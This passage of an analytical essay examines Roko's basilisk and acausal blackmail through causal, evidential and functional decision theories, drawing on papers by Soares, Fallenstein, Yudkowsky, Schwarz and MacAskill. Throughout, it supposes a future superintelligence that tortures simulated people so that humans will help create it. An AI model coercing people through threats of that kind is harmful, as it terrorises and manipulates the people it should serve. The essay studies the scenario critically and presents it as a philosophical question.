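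Alice's lack of knowledge about Bob may be a greater difficulty than the size of the brain. The post also quotes Andrew Critch, who argues that distant civilisations would reach agreements more easily by writing arguments or formal proofs about each other than by running simulations inside simulations. Some of these proofs are only a few lines long, so a human could follow them. But to prove anything about Bob, Alice would need reliable facts about how he makes decisions. Nobody has such facts about a machine that does not exist yet, so human ignorance protects her even if simulations are unnecessary.

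### Could a weak link be enough?

A commenter on Raemon's post asks why the AI would need such an exact relationship with its victim, since torturing people might be worthwhile if it made others even slightly more likely to cooperate.

The calculation above partly supports this. A real threat beats a bluff whenever a − b is greater than (1 − a)/50. If Alice would pay a real blackmailer 10% of the time, Bob does better with a real threat as long as she would pay a bluffer less than 8.2% of the time. With larger stakes, the difference can be even smaller. If her payment were worth a million times what he lost by punishing her, a difference of one in a million would be enough. A superintelligence that could simulate people using few resources, and cared a great deal about existing sooner, might be in that position.

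Threatening Alice with a worse punishment does not create this difference, though. It may make her more willing to pay when she only slightly suspects that the threat is real, but a bluffer can threaten endless torture as easily as a slap. If she cannot tell a bluff from a real threat, a and b rise together.

Soares argues that an AI whose workings are opaque to someone cannot offer her any assurance that a cheat could not also offer. This suggests that the difference is zero, but that is hard to prove. Alice and Bob might both ask what a rational blackmailer would do and think of the same good argument. Her fear would then depend slightly on the same logical facts as his decision. Nobody has shown that such a link exists between people and future AIs, or that it would be strong enough to matter. It is reasonable to think that any such link is too weak to matter, but no theorem supports this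 judgement about human ignorance.

Yudkowsky wrote only that the basilisk did not work "so far as I know", and he worried that describing the obstacle might help somebody find a way around it. He said there were other obstacles that he would not discuss, but these add little to the case because readers cannot assess them.

### Many possible blackmailers

Even if Alice could recognise a real threat, she might face more than one, since another AI could punish her for helping Bob. This resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, in which rival gods make it harder for the gambler to know which one to worship. But Bob threatens Alice because he expects to profit, so if rivals make her less likely to obey him, they also weaken his reason to threaten her. Rival gods don't have this second effect, because Pascal's God does not decide whether to reward belief by working out how gamblers will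 respond.

Suppose Alice faces many blackmailers with the same payoffs as Bob, and she will pay exactly one of them, chosen at random. Bob's threat is profitable on average only if the chance that she pays him is more than 1 in 51. If there are more than 51 blackmailers, including Bob, his threat loses him money on average, even though she is certain to pay someone.

*Is acausal extortion possible* argues that this objection offers no comfort. Suppose one blackmailer wants Alice to order chocolate ice cream and another wants her to order vanilla. Whichever she orders, one of them will punish her, so learning about acausal blackmail seems only to have made her less safe. Another user replies that Alice does not know what the blackmailers want, and asks how threatening her could then be rational. This is a good answer, because if the two threats leave her order unchanged, a blackmailer who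 punishes her gets nothing for the effort. Some agents might torture her anyway, out of cruelty, but they could do that even if she had never heard of acausal blackmail.

The objection is weaker if some demands are more likely than others. Almost any AI with goals would prefer to have been built sooner, while an AI that punishes people for helping to build AIs seems less likely. The same poster notes that an acausal trader could divide her efforts among possible partners according to how likely each is to exist. Perhaps Alice should then help bring about AI in general. But each AI wants its own creation, which may prevent another's, and she has little idea which of today's projects would lead to which AI. More rivals also reduce what Bob can expect from Alice, but his threat may still be worthwhile if he has enough to gain. If her compliance gained him a million times what he would lose by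 punishing her, it would take about a million equally likely blackmailers to make his threat unprofitable.

### The possibility that Alice is already in a simulation

Some people have tried to rescue the basilisk by dropping the deal between Alice and a future Bob. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* describes a scenario in which Alice may already live in a simulation whose creator will punish her if she answers no to this question: should she do everything she can to create observers who will ask themselves this same question and suffer if they answer no? If she answers no, she may turn out to be one of those observers.

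To argue that this is likely, the poster uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which a person should reason as if she were chosen at random from all observers. In the ordinary world, perhaps one person in 10,000 asks the question. If people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulations, almost every observer asks it. Alice is therefore about 10,000 times as likely to find herself asking it in the simulated world as in the ordinary one, so asking it multiplies the odds that she is in the simulated world by that factor.

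The result depends on the odds Alice started with. If she had thought the simulated world a one-in-a-billion possibility, she should now think it about one in 100,000. But the same evidence raises the odds of other strange possibilities just as much, such as a universe full of simulated people who ask the question and suffer if they answer yes. Alice would be just as likely to find herself asking it there, so the evidence doesn't help her decide which answer is safer. The poster concedes that any hypothesis on which most observers share her thoughts would benefit equally, and that this may lead to solipsism. The poster also doubts the method, because on another way of counting, exactly one observer is Alice in either world, and her asking the question may favour neither.

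The poster does offer a motive for punishing that would move even a CDT agent. The creator of the simulation may fear that it is in a simulation too, and that someone will punish it for failing to punish others. A commenter replies that such an agent would be busy placating its own simulator and would probably not waste time on people who died long ago, but admits that the threat might work if the simulator demanded that the agent punish those people. The argument then depends on a chain of agents, each threatening the next for the same odd reason, and the poster gives no independent reason to expect such a chain.

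The post *is acausal extortion possible* tries a different repair. It accepts that humans cannot model a superintelligence well enough to be blackmailed by one, so it makes the blackmailer an alien of ordinary intelligence who controls a superintelligence. The alien watches a simulation of Alice and resolves to torture many copies of her unless she does as it wishes. Since she cannot tell whether she is a copy, she may decide to obey. An alien may be simpler than a superintelligence, but as a commenter points out, people know nothing about aliens either. Alice would also have to model what the alien sees, including what it sees of her. The alien can bluff just as Bob can. If the original Alice would obey because she believed in the copies, the alien gains nothing more by making them.

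### When both agents are machines

Much of this reply would fail if Alice were an AI that could read Bob's code, because she could tell whether he was bluffing, what he wanted and how he differed from his rivals. A commenter under Raemon's post agrees that acausal extortion probably does not work between humans and AIs. But the commenter worries about what will happen after people develop advanced AI, whether or not it shares their values, because human ignorance will then no longer be a defence.

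Reading most of a blackmailer's code might not be enough to tell whether it would carry out a threat. Soares imagines an AI with a small hidden part that only a very capable partner could understand. The AI cooperates with partners who can read that part and cheats everyone else. A blackmailer could likewise hide the part of its code that makes this decision. But if Alice can read all of Bob's code and he does not follow CDT, she cannot count on him to back down merely because punishing her would be wasteful. Whether he has reason to threaten her then depends on how she would respond to a threat she knows is real.

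## The reply that an agent choosing policies refuses to pay

Even if Alice could read Bob's code and see that his threat was real, that would not mean she should pay. Yudkowsky took this view in his 2010 reply to Roko, which LessWrong reproduces. He called it an "obvious equilibrium" to accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail, but admitted that he could not prove this without "a better worked-out version of TDT".

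In game theory, an equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. With the payoffs used earlier, Alice ignoring threats and Bob making none is an equilibrium, since either of them would lose by switching. But so is Bob punishing refusal and Alice paying whenever he would punish her. Yudkowsky's remark doesn't explain why Alice should expect to end up in the equilibrium without blackmail.

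Later work on decision theory gives a reason to refuse. If Bob decides whether to threaten Alice by predicting how she would respond, she should judge her response partly by its effect on that prediction. If her policy is to pay when threatened, Bob threatens her and she loses 10, whereas if her policy is to refuse, he makes no threat and she loses nothing.

### Choosing a response before the threat arrives

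Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this reasoning with a case they call counterfactual blackmail. An AI has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher with a reputation for honesty obtains its source code and can therefore predict it perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost both him and the AI at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, during which the AI can stop it only by wiring him $100 million. He dislikes risk, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay.

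Suppose the AI follows CDT and the virus is already out. The AI will lose $100 million if it pays and at least $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. The researcher released the virus because he foresaw this. If the AI had been disposed to refuse, he would not have released the virus.

Anyone designing an AI that might meet this researcher would therefore want it to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent would agree if it were the designer, and would pay for a chance to bind itself to refuse before the researcher stole its code. The agent goes wrong because it chooses the best act only after the virus is out. Their first repair is to have the AI choose a policy, as in UDT 1.1, and then follow that policy whatever it observes. The best policy is to refuse if the virus appears, so the AI refuses when it does.

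An agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that responds to each observation as it comes, because "do whatever looks best given what you have seen" is itself a policy. It should therefore do at least as well on average, as judged before it has seen anything. An agent that always responds to its latest observation cannot follow some policies, such as refusing to pay even after a threat has made refusing the worse option.

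Soares and Fallenstein explain why the AI would disregard a virus that it can plainly see, which may still seem perverse. They say that, in a sense, the AI acts as if it could not tell whether it was seeing the virus or was only the researcher's prediction of itself seeing it. If it is the prediction, refusing stops the researcher from releasing the virus. This makes good sense if he predicts the AI by running its code. If he relies on a rough impression of how such machines behave, the AI has much less reason to think that its refusal would have changed his mind.

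### What timeless decision theory says once the threat has arrived

Since Roko based his argument on TDT, it matters whether a TDT agent would refuse too. It is not clear from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper that she would. Yudkowsky describes the timeless decision procedure only informally, and puts off the formal algorithm because he wants to add further steps to it. His description does not settle whether an agent who has just received a threat should still count the possibilities in which she never received one.

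On the usual understanding of TDT, an agent who follows it should not refuse to pay. She updates on what she sees, which is also why she would not pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging. If she were in the place of the stock-trading AI and had seen the virus, she would consider only worlds that contain it. In those worlds paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so she would pay. Controlling the output of her computation everywhere would not help her, because she would already have ruled out the worlds in which that output would have prevented the threat.

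If the researcher never errs, a world in which he has released the virus and she refuses is contradictory, and it is unclear what she should suppose about it. But even a tiny chance of error removes the contradiction, and a TDT agent who updates then has a straightforward reason to pay.

The paper's proof about an ideal agent called Gloria probably does not apply to counterfactual blackmail. Yudkowsky defines a class of "decision-determined" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what sort of choice the agent makes and not on how she arrives at it. Gloria knows which outcome goes with each sort of choice and makes the choice with the best outcome, so no other agent can systematically outperform her on these problems. But the definition covers only choices that the agent is certain to face. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the agent chooses whether to take one box or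 both, whatever the predictor foresees. In counterfactual blackmail, the researcher leaves alone an agent who would refuse, so she never faces the choice between paying and refusing. Blackmail of this kind therefore seems to fall outside the class, so Gloria's success probably does not show how a TDT agent should respond to it.

In Roko's scenario, Alice learns of the threat by working out what Bob's program does. If she treats his program as settled, she pays, as she would under CDT. If she chooses a policy, she also considers how his program would have differed if he had expected her to refuse. Roko's argument is therefore more troubling for TDT as Yudkowsky first described it than for UDT, even though Bob can make a credible threat more easily if he uses UDT himself.

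### Why choosing policies is not enough

An agent could choose policies but still judge them only by their causal consequences. Soares and Fallenstein change the story slightly to show that this is not a full repair. In their version, retro blackmail, the researcher obtains a copy of the AI's original source code, and the AI then gets a chance to modify itself before he decides whether to release the virus. Since he is predicting from the old code, he has to predict whether the AI will take that chance.

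The AI would benefit from modifying itself to refuse all such demands, because the researcher could work out from the original code that it would make this change, and so would not release the virus. But an AI that follows CDT sees no benefit in the change. It reasons that the researcher's model of it runs separately, so modifying itself now has no effect on what the model does. If the model would pay, the researcher will release the virus regardless, and the AI is better off remaining able to pay.

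The AI might even pay to stay vulnerable. Suppose it is certain that the researcher's model of it would reject the modification. It expects to lose $100 million if it stays as it is and $150 million if someone modifies it to refuse, so it would pay up to $49 million to prevent the modification. This is strange behavior for a rational agent, since its vulnerability is the reason it expects a threat.

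A version of CDT that chooses policies also pays here, because it too treats the researcher's model as independent of the AI. UDT avoids this mistake by combining the choice of policies with TDT's idea that identical computations give identical outputs. A UDT agent reasons that if it accepts the modification, the researcher's model of it will too. It therefore accepts, and the researcher has no reason to release the virus.

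In a case like Alice's, refusing to pay requires the same two conditions. She has to consider her response before treating Bob's threat as fixed, or she will pay because the threat is already there. She also has to think that his prediction of her depends on the reasoning she is now going through, or she will pay because she thinks that nothing about her could have prevented the threat.

### Mechanical blackmail

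Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to a similar problem with a larger gap between the demand and the harm. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both him and his victim. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless she wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He cannot stop the program once he starts it. The program sends her a letter explaining all this. He predicts her perfectly and starts the program if and only if he predicts that she would pay on receiving the letter.

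Suppose the victim follows CDT and has received the letter. The program is already running, and nothing she does can change that. She compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. The blackmailer can predict this reasoning, so he knows he can safely threaten her.

An EDT agent asks which act would be better news. Given that she has received the letter, paying would be news of a $1,000 loss and refusing would be news of a $1,000,000 loss, so she pays too. Before the blackmailer made his prediction, both agents would have paid for a binding commitment to refuse, since it would have saved them from the threat.

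An FDT agent compares two possible outputs of her decision function when its input is the blackmail letter. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer will have predicted this and sent the letter, and she loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", he will have predicted that and not run the program, so she loses nothing. So she refuses. As with the transparent boxes, she gives weight to possibilities she can see are not actual.

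If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, nobody who reasons like this ever receives the letter, so the choice to refuse it arises only if he can make mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that he has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser would pay. A policy of refusing then costs her $900 on average, while a policy of paying always costs $1,000. Under FDT, she should still refuse even when she is holding the letter and knows that he has made a mistake, although she will lose $1,000,000 that she could have saved for $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper, is among those who reject this conclusion. His *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) explains why he thinks the paper's account is wrong.

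An FDT agent refuses blackmail only when that is the cheaper policy, and has no special aversion to giving in. If the blackmailer's error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and the agent would pay. The paper gives the figure as 0.011%, but this looks like a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.

### When the letter is only bad news

Another case in the same paper shows that an agent can turn down a blackmailer without being able to resist threats. In XOR blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of the following holds:

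- she has no termites, and she would pay
- she has termites, and she would not pay

The letter explains this rule. (XOR, or "exclusive or", is the logician's term for exactly one of two statements being true.)

An EDT agent pays because, once she has the letter, paying would be proof that she has no termites and refusing would be proof that she has them. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. Because she would pay, she gets the letter only when she has no termites, and each time she gives away $1,000 for nothing.

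In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, a stock-trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher uses the same kind of letter to ask for $100 million. Whatever the AI does, the scandal costs it $0.6 million on average. An AI that would pay receives the letter in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, and so loses another $99.6 million on average. An AI that would refuse avoids this extra loss.

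The usual defence of EDT, that the agent can use what she knows about her own inclinations, does not help here. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly. Choosing a policy before the letter came would help, because deciding to refuse would then give her no evidence about termites, and she would see that paying adds to her expenses.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse, but for different reasons. A CDT agent refuses because paying has no causal effect on whether she has termites. An FDT agent considers what would happen if her decision function gave a different output on receiving the letter. A different output would change whether the letter comes, but not whether she has termites, so she sees no gain in paying.

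The two agents disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose both have refused, and both have termites. The CDT agent believes she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000. That would make the predictor wrong, although she knows he is never wrong. The FDT agent believes the predictor would have foreseen her payment and would not have written to her.

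In XOR blackmail, either way of thinking leads to a refusal. The termites would be there or not regardless of the letter, so the predictor is not threatening to cause anything. In mechanical blackmail, the CDT agent pays because the harm depends on whether she pays. Bob is also threatening to cause something, so mechanical blackmail is the relevant case for Alice. If an agent refuses to pay for good news about termites, we can infer little about how she would respond to Bob.

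### How accurate the blackmailer must be

The error rates that Yudkowsky and Soares use apply only to victims who would refuse. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, extends their reasoning to a blackmailer who can also be wrong about victims who would pay. Let q be the probability that he predicts the victim's policy correctly, whether she would pay or refuse. Paying costs her k, and she suffers a harm D if he threatens her and she refuses.

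If her policy is to pay, he threatens her with probability q, and she loses qk on average. If her policy is to refuse, he threatens her only when he errs, and she loses (1 − q)D. Refusing is the better policy when

(1 − q)D < qk, or equivalently q > D/(D + k).

In other words, the odds that he predicts her correctly must be greater than the ratio of the harm to the payment. The required accuracy varies a great deal from case to case:

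| Case | Payment | Harm | Refusing is better if accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
| Alice and Bob | 10 | 100 | 90.9% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Harm a million times the payment | 1 | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

If the harm is one and a half times the payment, refusing makes sense even against a fairly poor predictor. If the harm is a million times the payment, refusing makes sense only if the predictor errs less than about once in a million predictions. For any fixed error rate above zero, some harm is large enough to make paying the better policy. This is a problem for the reply to Roko, because his argument relies on an extreme punishment.

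The formula needs one adjustment for Roko's scenario, which strengthens Alice's case for refusing. The victim of mechanical blackmail pays only after she receives a letter. Alice receives nothing from Bob, so if her policy is to pay, she pays whether or not he will ever exist. Let e be the probability that he will exist and will make threats of this kind. If she pays, she loses k for certain, and if she refuses, she loses e(1 − q)D on average. With her usual figures and e = 1, refusing is better if Bob is more than 90% accurate. If e is only 1 in 500, she should refuse however bad he is at predicting her, because she loses at most 0.2 on average by refusing and 10 by paying.

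A severe enough punishment can still make paying the better choice. If the harm is a million times the payment and e is 1 in 500, Alice should refuse only if Bob is more than 99.95% accurate. It is hard to say whether he would be that accurate. A superintelligence might predict people extremely well, and the better it predicts Alice, the safer she is in refusing. But it would have to work from whatever records of her survived, and she cannot measure its accuracy. Her inability to model Bob is still a better reason not to worry.

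Bob also has less reason to be careful than the blackmailers in these papers. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses, so he should start the program only if he is more than 99.9% sure that she will pay. Bob gains 50 and risks only 1, so a chance of about 2% is enough for him.

This makes an unreliable policy of refusal very dangerous. Suppose that Alice would refuse 97% of the time and Bob knows it. The 3% chance that she pays is enough to make his threat profitable, so he makes it. She loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses, an average of 97.3. She would have done far better to pay every time and lose 10, or to refuse every time and receive no threat. Refusal protects her only if she is almost certain to refuse and Bob can tell.

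He must also be able to tell her apart from other people. Otherwise she may be one of the 980 in the earlier example who suffer because 20 others would pay. Her refusal would then protect her only if enough of the others reasoned so similarly that her decision also settled theirs, making the group no longer worth threatening.

### Proofs and their limits

Soares and Fallenstein describe one formal version of UDT that refuses blackmail. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The algorithm takes descriptions of the AI's program and its environment, which it treats as another program. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one it tries the available policies in turn, looking for a proof that the outcome will follow if the AI's program returns that policy. It returns the first policy for which it finds such a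 proof.

In a simplified version of retro blackmail, with no chance to self-modify, the outcomes in millions of dollars are 0, −100 and −150. The algorithm first looks for an action that provably leads to 0, the best outcome. It checks paying first, but an AI that pays gets blackmailed, so there is no proof that paying leads to 0. It then checks refusing. The researcher predicts the AI by running the same program, so if the program returns "refuse", he predicts "refuse" and does not release the virus. The two descriptions are enough to prove that refusing leads to 0, so the algorithm refuses.

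The proof shows that the reasoning behind refusal can be made exact in at least one case, but the algorithm has serious limitations. No real computer could run it, because determining whether a proof exists could require an endless search. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as forgivable in a definition of the best policy. A greater difficulty is that the algorithm needs a proof that a policy leads to a particular outcome. Such a proof may not exist if the environment involves chance, as it does when the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what the algorithm will do.

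The algorithm can give bad advice about a program that always refuses. Peano arithmetic can prove that such a program does not pay. In standard logic, anything follows from a false assumption, so arithmetic can also prove that if this program pays, the outcome will be 0. If the algorithm checks paying first, it will find this proof and recommend paying. The problem does not arise when the algorithm is choosing its own policy. If it could prove that it would not choose a certain policy, it would then choose that policy, which is impossible if arithmetic is consistent. But the example shows that nobody has a satisfactory general account of what would happen if a program did something it does not do.

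A simple game from Vladimir Slepnev (2011), which Soares and Fallenstein discuss, suggests that good prediction can also make an agent easier to exploit. A human and a UDT agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human doesn't understand UDT in detail but has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him, sees the 9, and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that the better predictor does worse. The human has made no threat, but he gets $9 of the $10 because he has left the agent to choose between $1 and nothing.

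More broadly, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they know of no "fair" problem in which FDT systematically does worse than a rival theory. This is not a proof, since they don't define "fair" exactly. Real blackmail also involves several agents, so it may matter whether FDT chooses single actions, as in their paper, or whole policies.

Neither paper proves in general that an agent choosing policies will resist blackmail. Where they show that refusing works, the problem stipulates that the blackmailer threatens the victim only if he expects her to pay. They do not show that refusing is best against a blackmailer who chooses his own policy and may decide to threaten her regardless of what he expects her to do.

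## The objection that refusing a real threat is irrational

Many philosophers think refusing is irrational even when the blackmailer threatens only people he expects to give in. They accept that it is useful to be the kind of person who refuses, but they think that someone who has already received a threat should give in if refusing would be worse for her.

### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In it he imagines someone who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public. She can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses, on the grounds that the blackmailer would probably have left her alone if she were the kind of person who refuses. "How is that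 even relevant?" Schwarz asks, since the blackmailer has already made his threat and she can no longer choose not to receive it.

Schwarz adds that the blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, so even someone who follows FDT may receive a threat. The victim is also certain that she will never face a similar situation again, so she cannot be refusing in order to deter future blackmailers.

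If a blackmailer demands a dollar and ruin would cost her $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million predictions. The more absurd a refusal looks, the more accurate the blackmailer has to be for FDT to recommend it. This makes Schwarz's case remote from ordinary life, but it doesn't answer his objection, because he can stipulate a blackmailer that accurate.

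### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

Decision theorists have long accepted that it can be better to be irrational. A known disposition to refuse protects a victim by keeping blackmailers away, but if a blackmailer threatens her anyway, refusing leaves her worse off than paying would.

Whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents therefore depends on what one compares. If two people hold the same blackmail letter, the one who follows CDT loses a dollar and the one who follows FDT is ruined. Over a lifetime, the FDT agent may still do better, because she receives fewer letters. Schwarz agrees that the lifetime comparison makes sense, and says it is the one that would matter to an engineer trying to build a successful agent, but he denies that it settles which act is rational. FDT would also lose the lifetime comparison in a world where somebody gave FDT agents only bad options, so an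 engineer there would avoid it.

Schwarz also argues that an FDT agent considers more than the effects of her own disposition. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who would rather be miserable than not exist. The man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT tells him to have children, because if FDT agents chose to remain childless, he would probably never have been born. A CDT agent in his position would remain childless, since he already exists.

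A commenter replies that the story contradicts itself if every ancestor was certain to choose as his son does, because the first ancestor had no such father to worry about and would have stayed childless. Schwarz answers that he meant the link between father and son to be imperfect. Another possible reply is that a family of CDT agents would have died out, but the son already exists, and it is hard to see why he should make himself miserable for that reason.

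### What would have happened if she had refused

FDT requires agents to suppose that a decision function has an output it cannot have, and Schwarz doubts that anyone knows how to do this. When mathematicians suppose something false in a proof, they accept whatever follows from it. By that standard, if FDT agents took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

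The supposition also makes the agent's probabilities break the laws of probability, since she presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on preference and belief. But Joyce assumes that the agent's probabilities still obey those laws when she supposes that she acts differently.

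It is also unclear whether she should suppose, when she imagines her function having a different output in this problem, that it has different outputs in other problems too. If so, she might choose an act here because a different act would benefit her in another problem.

The supposition is even stranger in blackmail cases. When an FDT agent considers refusing, the blackmailer has left her alone in most of the worlds she imagines, so she judges refusal mainly by worlds in which she doesn't refuse. Schwarz points out that those worlds can't be what would happen if she refused, because she doesn't refuse in them.

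Schwarz wonders why the blackmailed agent doesn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses in this situation. Such agents could exist, so the supposition is not impossible. If she reasoned this way, she would still refuse, which suggests that the case for refusing doesn't need a theory of impossible suppositions. But she would be judging a kind of agent, and Schwarz objects that this is the wrong thing to judge once she has received the letter.

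### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case with no blackmailer. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but she must pay $100 to take it. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her to predict her choice. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted that she would take Right, and left the box empty if it predicted Left. Its failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. It left a note saying that it predicted Right and so planted the bomb. She is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

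Under CDT and EDT, she takes Right and pays the $100. Under FDT, she takes Left and burns. A policy of taking Right costs her $100 almost every time. With a policy of taking Left, she loses her life only if the predictor errs, which is an average loss of a trillion-trillionth of what her life is worth to her. She therefore loses less on average by taking Left, unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

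MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. She doesn't need to calculate expected utilities or think about predictors. Taking Left violates the principle if she is certain that the bomb is there. MacAskill answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of such a thing by saying that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

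The choice has the same structure as blackmail, since paying $100 is like giving in and taking Left is like refusing. But nobody profits if she pays, so she cannot think of herself as standing up to a bully. This makes it easier to see that the argument for refusing implies that she must die to follow a policy that would have saved her $100 if the predictor had not made its one mistake.

A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that he does not say what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, then what the real agent would do on seeing a bomb did not influence the prediction, and even an updateless agent who sees a bomb takes Right. The case counts against FDT only if the predictor simulated her looking at the bomb. That detail is easy to add to the story, so the ambiguity does not answer the objection.

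MacAskill also doubts that an FDT agent would take one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Such a predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm, so on the most natural reading of FDT, the agent treats its success as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. By the same reasoning, she would pay a blackmailer who chose his victims by nationality. Bob may know very little about Alice, so it is unclear whether she would refuse him under FDT.

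There may be no fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if people in that country use the minus sign to mark positive numbers instead of negative ones, and different algorithms if the sign has its usual meaning. Whether an FDT agent takes one box, or refuses a threat, could then depend on how somebody chooses to read the symbols.

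### Judging a policy by the odds at the start

Supporters of the refusal reply that Schwarz and MacAskill describe only the agent who was unlucky. Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories in a comment under MacAskill's critique, argues that a decision problem should include how agents get into it, and that one should judge a policy by how well it does across everyone who goes through that process. Out of a trillion trillion agents disposed to take Left, about one would find a bomb, and the rest would save $100 each. On his account, the claim that UDT "gets the most utility" means its policies have the highest expected value by the agent's prior, the probabilities she held before she observed anything.

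MacAskill had objected that this standard would make people ignore what they learn. Someone who thought she preferred avocado sandwiches, but then found that she likes hummus better, would still have to choose avocado. Demski convincingly replies that a policy can assign a different choice to each thing the agent might learn, so the best policy by her old probabilities is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. Acting on what she learns is a mistake only when, as in blackmail, someone has predicted how she would respond to it.

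Demski's reply gives a clear meaning to the claim that updateless agents do best, at least for a single agent with no uncertainty about logic. It doesn't show that an agent who can see the bomb should care about the odds she faced earlier. In the comments under his own post, Schwarz proposes instead to judge a theory by how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, but he admits that he cannot prove it is the right one. The two sides disagree about which results should count, even though they agree on what each agent ends up with.

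Another reply in the same comments, from a LessWrong user called dxu, is that the person holding the letter might be only a hypothetical version of the victim, whom the blackmailer is considering, and that her decision helps determine whether she is real. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) instead attributes the disagreement to a misunderstanding. It argues that one-boxing must be right because agent and predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. Schwarz understands this dependence but denies that it gives a person a reason to act against her interests once the prediction has been made.

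### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that anyone can invent a problem in which followers of a particular theory do badly. For example, a mind reader could give a million dollars only to people who follow EDT. They limit their claim for FDT to "fair" problems, which they describe informally as those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. By this standard, a blackmailer who looks for people who will pay poses as fair a problem as Newcomb's predictor does.

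This is a good answer to the complaint that refusers do better only because somebody favours their theory. A CDT agent who refused out of stubbornness would escape the blackmailer too. But Schwarz's victim wants to know why she should lose everything to save a dollar, and the fact that the blackmailer treats all theories alike does not explain that.

Schwarz adds that the definition hides the original dispute in the words "depends only on". A causal theorist can say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the box, which the agent cannot control, so the problem is not fair. By the same reasoning, what a blackmail victim loses depends on a threat she can no longer prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares read the words differently because they think the prediction depends on the agent's decision. A causal theorist cannot use FDT's record in fair problems to choose between these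 readings.

### Agents who would pay to be bound

The argument from precommitment is harder to dismiss because it relies on CDT's own standards. Before the blackmailer made his prediction, a CDT agent would pay to bind herself to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that it is also rational to act as if one were bound. They add that a theory whose followers want to stop using it is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice.

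A causal theorist can accept the first claim and reject the inference. An agent who binds herself before the prediction causes the blackmailer to leave her alone, but refusing after the threat has no such effect. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce and another causal theorist, Simon Burgess, hold that it can be rational to want one thing beforehand and do another later. This position is consistent, though uncomfortable for an agent who must plan her life. The argument shows that CDT agents have a reason to become refusers. To show that an agent who never bound herself should refuse, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the principle that she should act as she would have bound herself to act, which Schwarz rejects.

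They also appeal to what a parent would want, saying it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on what the parent knows. A parent who could see that both boxes were full would hope she took both. Likewise, a parent who knew that blackmailers were looking for victims would hope the daughter was known to refuse, but a parent who learned that she already had the letter would surely hope she paid the dollar.

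FDT agents have the practical advantage that they don't need to bind themselves in advance, and an FDT agent who has already received the blackmail letter still doesn't want to switch to CDT. This is a strong reason to build agents that follow FDT, but it is weaker evidence about how to act, because the agent's approval of her own theory relies on the same hypotheticals that Schwarz disputes.

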